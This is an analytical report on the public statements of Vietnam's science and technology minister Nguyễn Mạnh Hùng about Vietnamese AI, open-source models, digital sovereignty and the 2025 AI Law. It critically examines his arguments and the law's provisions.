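# Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng's public statements on AI governance and Vietnamese AI

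## Statements on Vietnamese technology and AI before the AI Law, 2018 to July 2025

Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, a Vietnamese telecommunications executive and politician, was the minister in charge of digital technology from 2018 to April 2026, first at the Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) and then at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Vietnam had no national strategy for artificial intelligence when he took office, but by the time he left it had a Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), which he had presented to parliament in late 2025. He spoke about AI often during those years, mixing government plans with his own ideas, and most of what he said reached the public through his ministry or the state media.

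Hùng comes from Bắc Ninh, a province next to Hanoi. He studied electronics and telecommunications in the Soviet Union and later earned a master's degree in telecommunications in Australia and another in business administration at Vietnam's National Economics University, according to Vũ Tuân of the newspaper VnExpress. He made his career at Viettel, the defence ministry's telecoms company, and rose to run it. In July 2018 he moved to MIC as acting minister, and the National Assembly confirmed him that October.

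MIC oversaw the post, telecoms, the IT industry, the press, publishing and the internet. Its minister therefore had to both build up a domestic technology industry and police what people published with its products. That changed on 18 February 2025, when the National Assembly approved a smaller government, merged MIC with the old MOST and put Hùng in charge of the new ministry. According to the Vietnamese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), the new MOST had 26 departments, 16 fewer than the two previous ministries combined. Supervision of media and publishing went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism.

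### What a minister can decide

In Vietnam, a minister's speech may be a good guide to future policy, but it is not itself policy. The Communist Party is the only legal party, and its top leadership, the Politburo, sets direction through numbered resolutions. Ministries turn that direction into bills, which the government, meaning the prime minister and cabinet, sends to the National Assembly to debate and pass. The government then issues decrees and the ministries issue circulars, which contain much of the working detail. The Party also has views on how laws should be drafted, and on 30 April 2025 the Politburo devoted a resolution, No. 66, to reforming how the state makes and enforces them (Communist Party of Vietnam's *Về đổi mới công tác xây dựng và thi hành pháp luật* (2025)).

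Hùng sat on the Party's Central Committee for two terms but never on the Politburo, so he carried out the Party's direction more than he set it. A ministry may still help write the resolutions it later carries out. MOST's plan for the second half of 2025, for example, included advising the government on two new resolutions, on nuclear energy and on innovation, for the Politburo to issue. If no Politburo resolution, government decision or bill backs a promise in Hùng's speeches, the idea is his own for the time being.

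Resolution 57, which the Politburo issued on 22 December 2024, underlies most of the later speeches. It makes science, technology, innovation and digital transformation the main drivers of growth. Tô Lâm, the Party's general secretary, leads the committee that oversees it. At MIC's review of the year 2024, Hùng called the future merged ministry the central force for carrying out the resolution. He compared it with Resolution 10 of 1988, which gave farm households control over their own production and helped turn a hungry country into a food exporter. "Resolution 10 liberated labor; Resolution 57 liberates creativity," he said. He saw both as resting on the same rules: the state manages by objectives and does not dictate methods, professionals get both the power to decide and the responsibility, and whoever contributes shares in the gains.

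The comparison is attractive, but freedom from rules helps a farmer more directly than it helps a technology company. A farmer who gains control of a field can plant it next season. A company that wants to design chips or train a language model also needs capital, data and scarce specialists, which that freedom doesn't provide.

### Make in Vietnam

In his first years, Hùng pushed hardest for "Make in Vietnam", a slogan for technology that Vietnamese people design and master at home. It uses "Make" because a phone labelled "Made in Vietnam" may have been assembled in a foreign firm's factory from foreign designs, whereas "Make" is meant to put Vietnamese engineers at the start of the process. *Promoting technology enterprises* (2019), a report by the state broadcaster VTV, traced the slogan to similar campaigns in other countries and linked it to a target of 100,000 technology firms by 2030.

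At a technology exhibition in Cambodia in March 2019, Hùng described a "Make in Vietnam 4.0" programme for connected devices, 5G chips and monitoring cameras, and offered to set up factories with other Southeast Asian countries (VietnamPlus' *Minister highlights Vietnam's contributions to ASEAN in Industry 4.0* (2019)). The formal launch of "Make in Vietnam" came on 9 May 2019 in Hanoi, at the first national forum on developing Vietnamese technology companies. Prime Minister Nguyễn Xuân Phúc attended with more than 1,000 delegates, according to VietnamPlus' *'Make in Vietnam' to help Vietnam prosper*.

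The minister's economic argument there rested on the middle-income trap. A poor country can grow for a time on cheap labour, but it loses that advantage as wages rise and has nothing to replace it unless its firms have become more productive. "If we only assemble, we will not solve the issue of productivity," he told the forum. Vietnam had to move into designing and owning technology, which brings in more per worker than assembly. He also made a security argument, that a technology industry would support national defence and so a lasting peace. As an example he cited a private Chinese start-up that made reusable missiles, and he thought young Vietnamese engineers could do the same.

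The minister's plan for getting there relied mostly on demand. He argued that technology companies need a market and that the government, as the largest spender in any country, can help create them through what it buys. The Hanoi Times' *"Make in Vietnam" helps the country move forward* (2019) also reports his proposals for special zones to test incentives and for a technology development fund that the public would pay into and manage. He wanted large Vietnamese corporations to invest in technology, and overseas Vietnamese to come home or work with firms there. The most durable of these ideas was the state as first customer, which came back in 2025, applied to AI.

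At the forum, the minister defined the slogan as creation, design and production all taking place in Vietnam. Taken literally, this excludes nearly every electronic product, because nearly all of them contain imported chips. A target of 100,000 firms also does not measure what he wanted, because a company that resells foreign software counts as much as one that writes its own.

### AI in the MIC years

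In June 2020 the prime minister approved a national digital transformation programme that grouped AI with blockchain and virtual reality as core technologies in which Vietnam might skip stages that other countries had gone through. A separate national AI strategy followed in January 2021 and aimed to put Vietnam among the top four countries in Southeast Asia and the top 50 in the world by 2030. The prime minister chose the old MOST to lead it, so Hùng's ministry had only a supporting part. Hùng took over the strategy with the merger, and *AI law to be enacted in 2025* (Khanh Chi, 2025) reported that by September 2025 he was promising to update it.

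ChatGPT's arrival tested Make in Vietnam, and domestic firms did poorly at first. VietNamNet's *Vietnam's big tech firms remain indifferent to ChatGPT* described companies with more statements than products. The head of BKAV, a security software firm, had said that the best local chatbot would draw on Vietnamese data, history and culture, and on technology that Vietnamese people had mastered. This applied the minister's slogan to chatbots, but BKAV had announced no such product. Cốc Cốc, which makes a browser and search engine, had promised a Vietnamese-language tool for the second quarter of 2023 but had not yet delivered it. The criticism carries more weight because VietNamNet was MIC's own newspaper.

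Hùng discussed generative AI at MIC's half-year conference on 30 June 2023, where he said virtual assistants were among the most effective things AI offered. The provincial newspaper Báo Trà Vinh (2023) reprinted his remarks from VietNamNet. He argued that officials may do only what the law allows and face a "forest" of regulations, so an assistant that can find the right rule reduces both their workload and their legal risk. Such assistants had existed for a long time, he said, but large language models had made the breakthrough. He therefore said Vietnam should develop a Vietnamese language model alongside the assistants, and other firms could then build on the model, for instance to give every citizen legal help.

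This reasoning leaves out the harm that language models' confident wrong answers do in work that depends on exact rules. An official who relies on a clause the model invented faces more legal risk than before. The case for assistants holds if the official checks the text of the rule, but checking reduces the saving.

The remarks led to official action within weeks. In mid-July MIC chose Viettel, the minister's former company, to research and test a Vietnamese model and an assistant for the ministry's staff during 2023. At the end of the month the ministry issued a plan that set targets for 2025 of at least one Vietnamese language model able to serve other AI applications and a virtual assistant in every state agency. The main obstacles MIC identified were collecting enough Vietnamese text, including examples of instructions and answers, and building the computing capacity to train on it.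 Viettel's share of the work covered tools for gathering and labelling data, and interfaces that let other developers use the model.

The plan called for the model to use Vietnamese knowledge and training data that had been screened. Screening may mean only removing errors and junk, which every developer does, but the ministry also supervised the press, so it could equally mean removing political content.

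By October 2023 Viettel's cyberspace centre was presenting its model and assistant at a quarterly MIC conference that Hùng chaired (another article in Báo Trà Vinh, 2023). Hùng also became more ambitious, speaking of an assistant for each state agency and, in time, one for each official (Tuổi Trẻ's *Tiến tới 1 công chức có 1 trợ lý ảo*). On 12 November 2024 he took questions in the National Assembly with what he said was a virtual assistant alongside him. Viettel AI's *Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2024), which reports this, comes from the company that was developing such assistants for the state. It is good evidence that he was willing to be seen using one, but it gives little information about how well the assistant worked.

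Most of the National Assembly's questions to him concerned older technology. On 4 November 2022 Lê Thị Song An, a deputy from Long An province, complained that the authorities were sometimes slow to deal with false and harmful information online, which gave it time to spread. The minister agreed that delay was the danger and replied that the state had moved its rules on fake news from a circular to a decree, a higher form of regulation, specified who was responsible for what, and shortened the deadlines for network operators (Công Thương's *Xử lý chậm sẽ lan truyền rất rộng*). Two years later, at the session with the virtual assistant, he said that Vietnam was completing a legal framework to punish the platforms themselves as well as individual users. He told deputies that social networks helped people communicate and do business but also carried many risks (Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam to stiffen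 regulations on violating social network platforms* (2024)).

By contrast, human rights organisations abroad, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, object that Vietnam makes platforms remove peaceful criticism of the government. The minister's answers address the deputy's worry about speed, but not this objection, which is about who decides what is false. Faster removal makes that objection more serious.

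On 12 November 2024, the minister listed AI among the technologies behind a sector with revenue of US$150 billion a year, along with the internet of things, big data, cloud and quantum computing, blockchain, virtual reality and cybersecurity. VOV's *Revenue of information, communications sector hit US$150 billion annually* (2024) put that revenue at a third of the country's GDP. The comparison overstates the sector's weight, because revenue includes the cost of imported parts and GDP counts only the value added in Vietnam. The difference is large for an industry that assembles so much from foreign components, and Make in Vietnam was supposed to reduce it.

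### From the merger to the missing bill

AI quickly became a higher priority for Hùng in 2025. On 11 February, a week before the merger, he called for a high-performance computing centre for AI and for large state orders to Vietnamese firms. Both requests drew on earlier positions, since MIC had named computing capacity as an obstacle in its 2023 plan and Hùng had proposed state purchasing at the 2019 forum. By March he was telling the merged ministry to put AI at the centre of its work on science, innovation and digital transformation. He also asked for tax incentives for research spending and a study of other countries' strategies and core technologies (Bavutex's *Lấy AI làm trọng tâm của KH&CN, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2025)).

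Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI came on 14 June 2025, in a chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry (the DTI Law), which is mainly meant to promote the industry, including semiconductors. *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that these "initial provisions", due to take effect on 1 January 2026, put Vietnam among the earliest in the region to write rules specifically for AI into law.

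A month later MOST apparently had no plans for further AI legislation. At its half-year review on 14 July, Deputy Minister Phạm Đức Long named four bills for the National Assembly's autumn session: amendments to the laws on intellectual property, high technology and technology transfer, and a new Law on Digital Transformation. *The Ministry of Science and Technology determines the focus of breakthroughs* (Hạo Thiên, 2025) gives the list, and the minister's own speech to the review, which MOST printed in a collection of 38 speeches, has the same four bills. None was an AI law, which makes sense on its face, since the National Assembly had legislated on AI only four weeks before.

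The position changed in late August, when the government assigned MOST to draft an AI law, according to IAPP. On 29 August the minister announced at a forum on AI that Vietnam would pass one by the end of the year (The Hanoi Times, *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy*). MOST still spoke of four bills at its September press conference. The government did not add the AI bill to the autumn session until 6 October, through Resolution 307, and on 31 October the ministry listed five bills (Hạo Thiên, 2025, *The Ministry of Science and Technology focuses on completing 5 draft laws*).

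The government's reason for changing course is less clear than the timing. Pressure from the Party is one plausible reason, since Tô Lâm had asked the steering committee for Resolution 57 to treat AI as a spearhead and a breakthrough (Lao Động's *The General Secretary requested to identify AI as a spearhead, a breakthrough*). But treating AI as a spearhead does not require a separate law, and the request could equally have led to more money or a new programme. The ministry itself may have asked for the task.

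In July 2025, the minister expected nine laws from his ministry that year. Vietnam Law Magazine's *10 laws on science and technology adopted in 2025* lists ten. The additional one, the AI Law, took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced the DTI Law's entire general framework for AI, as Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) explains. Parliament had passed the earlier rules in June 2025, and they had been in force for two months when they were replaced.

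## The programme for Vietnamese AI in the speeches of August to October 2025

While his ministry drafted the AI Law, Hùng gave three speeches on what he wanted Vietnamese AI to become. In the first, at the "AI in the Digital Era" forum on 29 August 2025, he announced the law and described AI as national infrastructure. The second, in Hanoi on 15 September, was the fullest, and the ministry's journal printed the whole text the next day as *AI supports, but does not replace human thinking, values, and responsibilities* (2025). The third was a short address to a meeting of ministers in Ninh Bình on 27 October, and the journal published it as *Opening remarks by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2025). On 5 December, five days before the National Assembly passed the law, the journal ran a reworked version of the September speech, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI*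 (2025).

The September conference was partly a security event. The Party's Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics organised it with MOST and the ministries of defence and public security, and two Politburo members helped chair it, as VietNamNet reported. One of them, the public security minister Lương Tam Quang, warned that people could use AI to breach security and cause social instability. The other, the academy's director Nguyễn Xuân Thắng, pointed to the risk of losing control of systems that teach themselves (Hạo Thiên's *Do not let artificial intelligence get out of control*). Hùng, whom both outranked in the Party, also spoke about danger but spent most of his time on growth.

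### From infrastructure to a home market

Hùng's central idea was that AI is "intellectual infrastructure", comparable to electricity, telecommunications or the internet. Every firm, school, hospital and government office would come to depend on it, so a country without it would fall behind in all of them at once. He concluded that everyone should have AI and that the state should ensure Vietnam has its own. The state would build a national supercomputing centre for AI and share open data. Vietnam would "AI-ize" as it had electrified, only faster, and teach people to use AI in a mass campaign like the old literacy drives.

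The comparison with electricity is a good argument for public investment in AI, but a weaker one for developing it in Vietnam. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so a country that imports it risks only higher prices and interrupted supply. A better reason for wanting domestic AI is that models differ in the knowledge they contain and the answers they will give. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, while power lines last for decades, so a national computing centre needs repeated investment.

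At a conference on open-source technology on 3 November, Hùng announced US$300 million over three years for the centre's shared supercomputing, with a first phase of US$100 million in 2026, according to The Hanoi Times' *Open AI technologies key to Vietnam's digital sovereignty and sustainable growth* (2025). At 2025 prices, the full sum would buy several thousand high-end AI chips, enough to adapt existing models and train modest ones. The leading American companies were already using clusters many times larger.

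He also promised every Vietnamese person a digital assistant. He said the population would not grow but "societal intelligence will at least double". That assumes each assistant adds as much intelligence as its owner has, and that the owner uses it well. In the December version he added that assistants had once been for officials of ministerial rank and above and had cost thousands of dollars, whereas an ordinary citizen could now have one for ten dollars. He did not say whether this was a monthly price or who would pay it. At ten dollars each, assistants for 100 million people would cost US$1 billion, or US$12 billion a year if the charge is monthly.

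Hùng preferred the term "AI transformation" to "AI application". He defined it as comprehensively restructuring the operations of an organisation, an industry or the whole country around AI. By this definition, a tax office that gives its clerks a chatbot has only applied AI unless it also redesigns how people file returns and how officials check them. The history of electricity supports the distinction. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big improvements came when owners rearranged the work around many small motors. That rearrangement took decades, so "as quickly as possible" is a doubtful target. Hùng kept the idea after leaving office as minister. In September 2026 Dân trí reported his advice that businesses should redesign themselves rather than add more AI.

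Transformation also fits awkwardly with another of his themes, that AI is an assistant and humans make the final decisions. A clerk can easily ignore a chatbot's advice, but if an office has reorganised so that software handles thousands of cases a day, the clerk who signs them off may have neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree. Hùng did not explain how a transformed organisation would keep humans in charge.

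His industrial argument ended with the need for demand. "Without a market, Vietnamese AI enterprises will remain small forever," he said, and without applications there would be no market. He therefore saw getting companies and state agencies to use AI as the fastest way to create Vietnamese AI firms. The government would spend more on AI, and MOST's National Technology Innovation Fund (NATIF) would put "at least 30-40%" of its money into AI applications. Small and medium-sized firms would receive vouchers to spend on Vietnamese AI. In 2019 he had argued for the state as first customer, and he now added private buyers and a subsidy to attract them.

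The size of the pledge is unclear. "At least 30-40%" commits the fund to 30 per cent, although VietNamNet reported it as at least 40. In November Hùng again spoke of 40 per cent, but of the national budget for research, development and innovation, which is a different and probably much larger sum. At the same event he said that 5 per cent of the national science and technology budget was about US$100 million a year, which implies a total of about US$2 billion. If the 40 per cent applied to a budget of that size, AI projects would receive about US$800 million a year.

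Vouchers can help a young industry find its first customers, but they can also keep weak products on the market. A good test of a voucher scheme is how many firms buy again at full price. It is also unclear what counts as Vietnamese AI. A Hanoi company might sell a chatbot built on an American or Chinese model and run it on rented foreign servers. Subsidising such products would send part of the money abroad, but excluding them might leave little to buy. Make in Vietnam had the same problem with imported chips.

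It is also doubtful that too little use of AI was the main obstacle. At the August forum, Deputy Minister Phạm Đức Long said that three out of four enterprises were already applying AI, according to The Hanoi Times. In the Thanh Niên newspaper article *Điểm nghẽn khiến AI bị 'mắc kẹt trong phòng kính'*, Khương (2026) reported that most Vietnamese firms had not got past trials because they lacked data infrastructure and computing power. Both can be true, since a firm running one trial may count as applying AI. In that case, the supercomputing centre does more than vouchers to remove the obstacle.

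### Sovereignty and open source

For Hùng, digital sovereignty depended on data, infrastructure and AI technology. Vietnam was weakest in technology, where large foreign companies own the core inventions, but he thought data could make up for some of this weakness. "Technology is global, but data is local," he said. A Vietnamese company knows the language and customs, and may hold specialised records that nobody else has, even if a foreign company has the better model. Global applications such as ChatGPT could therefore exist alongside "countless national applications", but important specialised applications had to run on Vietnamese infrastructure.

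This argument is more convincing for some data than for others. Hospital records, land registers and factory measurements are local, and a foreign developer can't collect them from the internet. But a great deal of ordinary written Vietnamese is on the public web, and foreign companies train on it too. The lasting advantage is therefore mostly in records that are not public. The state holds many of these, and Vietnamese firms benefit only if it gives them access.

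Hùng wanted Vietnam to catch up on technology through open standards and open source. Vietnamese engineers would start from other people's work, master it, and publish improvements for others to build on. In Ninh Bình he told the visiting ministers that open-source AI lets "small nations and startups" develop advanced technologies together. Hồ Đức Thắng, who directs the National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation, made the argument more sharply at the November conference, contrasting self-reliance with dependence on closed "black box" technologies controlled by others.

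Open models do have large advantages for a small country. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A Vietnamese hospital could use such a model without sending patient records abroad, and the developer could not switch off a copy the hospital had already downloaded. Engineers can also train the model further on Vietnamese law or medicine for a small fraction of what it would cost to build one from nothing. Using open models is probably the only realistic way for Vietnam to get capable models under domestic control on a computing budget of US$300 million.

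But this control extends only to a copy of the model. Most developers of open models do not publish their training data, so Vietnamese engineers could not rebuild the model and would have trouble finding out what went into it. They would also depend on a foreign company to keep publishing new versions. A model also reflects its developer's decisions about which questions to refuse and whose account of history to give. If the developer is Chinese, this matters in Vietnam, which disputes islands and waters with China. Further training can change such answers, but engineers have to find them first. Even with all the parameters, they may not know why a model answers as it does, so open models are also partly black boxes.

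Open source does not reduce Vietnam's dependence on foreign chips. An export restriction or a shortage could delay the national supercomputing centre even if all its software were open. NVIDIA (2025), the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, counted more than 61,000 developers in Vietnam on its platform in September 2025. The figure comes from a supplier advertising its reach and does not measure how many chips Vietnam owns, but it suggests that many Vietnamese developers are building skills around one foreign company's products, which makes a later switch harder.

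Nguyen Hoang Hung, the chief technology officer of Viettel AI, argued that whoever controls the infrastructure will control the value chain of the whole AI industry (Viettel AI's *AI infrastructure is a vital pillar for the digital future* (2025)). Viettel builds such infrastructure, so it has an interest in this view. Still, if the view is even roughly right, a data centre in Vietnam full of imported chips gives the country control over where its data is stored and who may use the machines, but not over their supply. Experts were still making the point in August 2026, when Đại Đoàn Kết's *Muốn làm chủ AI, phải làm chủ hạ tầng* (2026) reported their view that Vietnam needed to master the strategic components step by step. They also said AI would need electricity and the power grid.

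Openness became more prominent in Hùng's wording during the autumn. He ended the September speech with a seven-word "Declaration on Vietnam's AI", which the journal's English text gives as transformation, humanity, safe, self-reliant, cooperative, inclusive and sustainable. VietNamNet and Việt Nam News' *AI positioned as a catalyst for global advancement* both left out "transformation", so he may not have said it aloud. By 27 October "open" had taken its place in the list, and the December version kept the new word. The change may just be tidying, because "transformation" describes what Vietnam would do with AI and the other words describe the AI itself. Hùng had already called open source Vietnam's strategy in September, so the new wording did not mark a change of policy.

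The English text from Ninh Bình also had "sovereign" where the September one had "self-reliant". The words differ in meaning, since a government can exercise sovereignty by forbidding foreign companies to store its citizens' data abroad even if it cannot build a data centre by itself.

The December version added the claim that openness is "a way to ensure safety". Outside researchers can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed, but anyone can also strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. At the November conference, Hoàng Quang Huy of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that open AI had to come with safety measures and common standards, and named supply chain weaknesses among the risks.

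### Six viewpoints for the law

In September Hùng promised a national code of AI ethics, in harmony with international standards but adapted to Vietnam. He also listed six viewpoints on which MOST would build both the AI Law and a new national strategy to replace the one from 2021:

1. manage AI according to its level of risk;
2. ensure transparency and accountability;
3. place humans at the centre;
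4. encourage domestic AI development and self-reliance;
5. use AI as a driver of fast and sustainable growth;
6. protect digital sovereignty.

Managing by risk means that a spam filter faces few rules and a system that helps diagnose cancer faces many. Transparency concerns whether people can learn that AI was involved in a decision, and accountability concerns whom they can hold responsible for it. Hùng had explained the human-centred viewpoint in August, saying that AI must serve humanity and not replace it. He had also asked for AI to develop quickly, but safely and humanely, which joins the growth viewpoint to the first three. His deputy Long had told the same forum that computing infrastructure was the backbone of sovereignty. Long also said that AI had started three "races", in computing infrastructure, data and governance, and that data was the most critical.

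Only the first three viewpoints concern control, and lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere have adopted similar principles. The other three are industrial policy. Putting both in one law is reasonable for a country that has little AI industry to regulate, but it means MOST must promote the same companies it has to restrain. If a Vietnamese firm built a medical system that was less accurate than a foreign rival, holding it back would fit the viewpoint on risk management, but helping it into hospitals so that it could improve would fit the one on self-reliance. Hùng did not rank the viewpoints, so whoever applies the law must decide which takes priority.

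### "And" instead of "or"

Hùng's answer to conflicts of this kind was very general. He said that if he had to sum up Vietnam's path in one word, it could be "and". He listed many pairs that Vietnam should combine, including global and local, cooperation and self-reliance, Big Tech and startups, creativity and control, and open data and protected data. In his view, people had mainly used "or" throughout history, and a civilisation's level depended on how far it had learned to replace "or" with "and". In December he added that "or" was why there had been so many wars.

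Some of these pairs involve no conflict. A country can use both generative AI, which produces text and images, and analytical AI, which finds patterns in data. Big Tech and startups compete, but a market usually has room for both. Open and protected data are harder to combine. The government can pursue both across the whole country, for example by publishing weather records and keeping medical ones private, but the two aims conflict when they apply to the same records. Vietnamese companies would like to train medical models on hospital files, which are the kind of local data that Hùng counted as their advantage, but patients have good reason to want those files kept confidential.

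Hospitals could remove names before sharing the files, or let approved researchers work on them inside a secure system. Both are sensible compromises, but files without names are less useful and patients may still be identifiable, while a secure system shuts out small firms that cannot get approval. Somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much progress, and joining the two aims with "and" does not settle that. At most, it is a useful warning against giving up either aim too early. Hùng himself did not always follow it. He chose the national over the global when he said that important specialised applications must run on Vietnamese infrastructure.

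He then applied the word to AI and its dangers. AI might be more powerful than nuclear energy, he said, so its problems "may be greater than the atomic bomb". VietNamNet toned this down and did not mention the bomb. Hùng described AI and its problems as twins, like yin and yang. He said people could not eliminate the problems but had to live with them and manage them wisely, and he did not conclude that Vietnam should slow down. In his view, AI would mature by meeting the problems it created and could itself solve some of them, for example by helping to train people who work on AI and to detect breaches of AI ethics.

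The second example has some merit. No human team can read everything a widely used system produces, so automatic monitoring is often the only kind that can keep up. But a monitor that resembles the system it checks may miss the same problems, and somebody still has to act on what it finds. Both examples are also very minor compared with the atomic bomb. Governments have tried to contain nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and controls on uranium and plutonium, and Hùng proposed nothing similar for AI in the speech. His idea of maturing through problems suits mistakes that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. If some AI failures could be worse than a nuclear explosion, people should plan to prevent even the first one rather than learn from it.

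### The narrow corridor

The Ninh Bình roundtable brought together nearly 300 delegates from government agencies, international organisations and companies, according to Báo Ninh Bình's *Minister-level roundtable on AI governance held in Ninh Binh* (2025). Hùng told them that AI had to walk "a narrow corridor - between chaos and control, between freedom and fear". He said the task was to guide innovation, not to slow it, and that a strong state would safeguard human values while an open society would support creativity and dialogue. He then repeated most of the pairs he had joined with "and" in September, this time as things to balance. The new wording is better because it implies that more of one may mean less of the other.

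The phrase closely resembles the title of *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, although there is no source in the published speech. They argue that political liberty exists only in a narrow space where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. If the state is too weak, people live in fear of violence or under the rule of custom, and if it is too strong, they live under despotism. Staying in that space takes constant effort, because society has to become better at controlling the state whenever the state gains new powers.

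Hùng's version also has a strong state and an active society, but its citizens create and discuss while the state looks after values, whereas in the book citizens organise to restrain the state. He also put freedom at one edge of the corridor, opposite fear and in the same position as chaos, while Acemoglu and Robinson place liberty inside it. This may be too close a reading of a short welcoming address, and Hùng may simply have liked the rhythm. Even so, AI has to stay in his corridor, and he named no limit on the state that guides it.

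This matters because states are among the most powerful users of AI, for example in policing and surveillance. Three weeks before the roundtable, a draft of the AI Law, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), exempted systems developed and used solely for defence, security, intelligence and ciphers. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so such an exemption isn't unique to Vietnam. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, it matters more whether courts, journalists and opposition parties can challenge the state's use of AI from outside. Vietnam is a one-party state, and the Party oversees both the courts and the press.

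## The case for the AI Law and what parliament passed, November and December 2025

The AI Law took less than four months from the government's assignment to the final vote, whereas the European Union spent more than three years on its AI Act. MOST's drafters had version 2.0 on 6 October 2025 and version 5.0 by 10 October. Companies sent comments to a Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry workshop in mid-October. The National Assembly's science committee issued its appraisal on 17 November. In the same week, Hùng defended the bill before the Standing Committee, the senior deputies who steer the assembly's work, and on 21 November he presented it to the full assembly. VNA's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025) announced a debate for 27 November, and deputies passed the law on 10 December.

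Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that 429 of 434 deputies voted in favour and gave this as 90.7 per cent, but 429 is 98.8 per cent of 434. The newspaper's percentages for this law and two others passed the same day all fit a total of 473, presumably the assembly's whole membership. So about 39 deputies took no part, and only five of those who did withheld their support. The other two laws passed by almost identical majorities. Votes like these are a poor guide to what deputies thought of a bill, and the science committee's objections are a better one.

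### Why a law, and why so soon

Hùng argued to the Standing Committee that Vietnam should legislate early. *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), published in the ministry's journal, VJST, gives the government's reasoning that lawmaking is falling further behind technology and that people can already use deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, for fraud, defamation and fake news. Deepfakes are a good reason to legislate early, since marking a fake when software makes it does more than punishing the fraudster afterwards. The government also mentioned autonomous weapons, but these are a poor reason because the bill excluded defence.

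Parliament had already passed an AI chapter in June, but Hùng said the new law would fill legal gaps. The assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, said the country still needed a comprehensive framework for AI research, development and use, according to Viet Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

Hùng addressed the risk that an early law would soon be out of date with a framework law, in which parliament fixes the principles and the government supplies the details by decree. On 10 December he reported that the bill avoided fixed lists of technologies. The prime minister would keep a list of high-risk systems and update it in "real time" without amending the law. The science committee accepted the approach, though it noted that amendments might still be necessary before long. Mẫn wanted Vietnam to "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go".

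The drawback of this flexibility is that the law leaves much undecided. In 18 of its 35 articles, parliament left details to the government, including how to judge a system's risk and how to label its output. The enacted law also gives no figures for fines. The November bill had set a maximum of 2 billion đồng (about US$76,000) for organisations, or up to 2 per cent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations, VNA reported.

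A company with a new product could not tell from the law whether the product was high-risk, and it had 81 days before the rules took effect. FPT, a large Vietnamese IT company, had anticipated this problem. Its *Y kien dong gop du thao Luat AI* (2025) asked the state for detailed guidance, trial schemes, experts to help small firms, and templates they could copy. It suggested AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, as a model. Article 25 of the law promises startups and small firms free templates, self-assessment tools and advice, and help with the cost of assessments, but it doesn't give anyone more time.

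Hùng also had to explain how one law could both restrict AI and promote it. In his December report, he said the law's safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the EU and South Korea, while its growth measures resembled Japan's. Japan's AI law has no fines. The two approaches can fit together if strict duties apply to a short list of dangerous systems and subsidies go to the whole industry, but they conflict when a subsidised product is on the list.

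The science committee wanted the bill to say "harmonizing" instead of "balance". Its chairwoman, Nguyễn Thanh Hải, argued that management and promotion are not opposing goals, because transparent rules support lasting growth (VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the proposed change). The enacted articles use neither word. Hùng had made a similar point in September, when he recommended "and" over "or". But the committee still described a trade-off when it warned that strict rules could slow development and loose ones could let risks get out of control.

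VietnamPlus' *Resolution No.57* reports that after the vote, Hùng also argued that the law governs how people apply and use AI but does not regulate the models, because they change so quickly. He called this international practice, which is only partly right. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and stricter ones where a model poses a systemic risk. MOST had considered something similar. The 10 October draft, the National Assembly's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), defined systemic risk from such models, and the science committee later asked for provisions on foundation models, but the final law includes neither.

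Regulating AI by its use makes sense when the danger depends on the use, as with a program that is harmless in a game but risky in a hospital. It works less well when a flaw in one model reaches thousands of products whose makers cannot repair it. It also leaves little in the law to address a danger on the scale of the atomic bomb, to which Hùng compared AI, because a disaster of that size would more likely come from a powerful model's capabilities than from how one office uses it.

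### The six viewpoints in the articles

All six viewpoints that Hùng had listed in September have at least one article in the enacted text, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

| Viewpoint | Main articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manage AI by risk | 9, 10, 13–15 | Three risk levels, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems |
| Transparency and accountability | 11, 14, 15, 29 | Notices, labels, explanations to officials, compensation |
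| Humans at the centre | 4, 14, 27 | Human control over AI; officials stay responsible for decisions |
| Domestic AI and self-reliance | 18 | Priority for core technology, Vietnamese-language models and open source |
| Growth | 5, 20–25 | Incentives, a fund, supervised trials, vouchers, training |
| Digital sovereignty | 16, 17 | National infrastructure for listed applications; a state database for AI |

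The articles on risk, transparency and human control impose duties on companies and officials. Those on self-reliance and growth mostly commit the state to "encourage" or "prioritise" something, and none specifies a sum of money.

On 21 November, Hùng presented four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, medium and low. The final text keeps the other three but drops "unacceptable", and moves the practices he had listed under it to Article 7, on prohibited acts. This narrowed the ban. Under the November bill, a system could be unacceptable because it was capable of severe, irreparable harm. Article 7 prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, so a dangerous system with an innocent purpose is now high-risk, and its supplier may put it into use after an assessment. The authorities can still order a suspension or recall after a serious incident.

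The banned purposes include deliberately and systematically deceiving people with imitations of real people or events, where this seriously harms their rights. The article also bans exploiting vulnerable groups, such as children, old people and ethnic minorities, to harm them or others, and making or spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. Disabling human oversight and removing required labels are banned too. The article does not mention social scoring or live face recognition by police in public places, which the EU's AI Act bans or tightly restricts.

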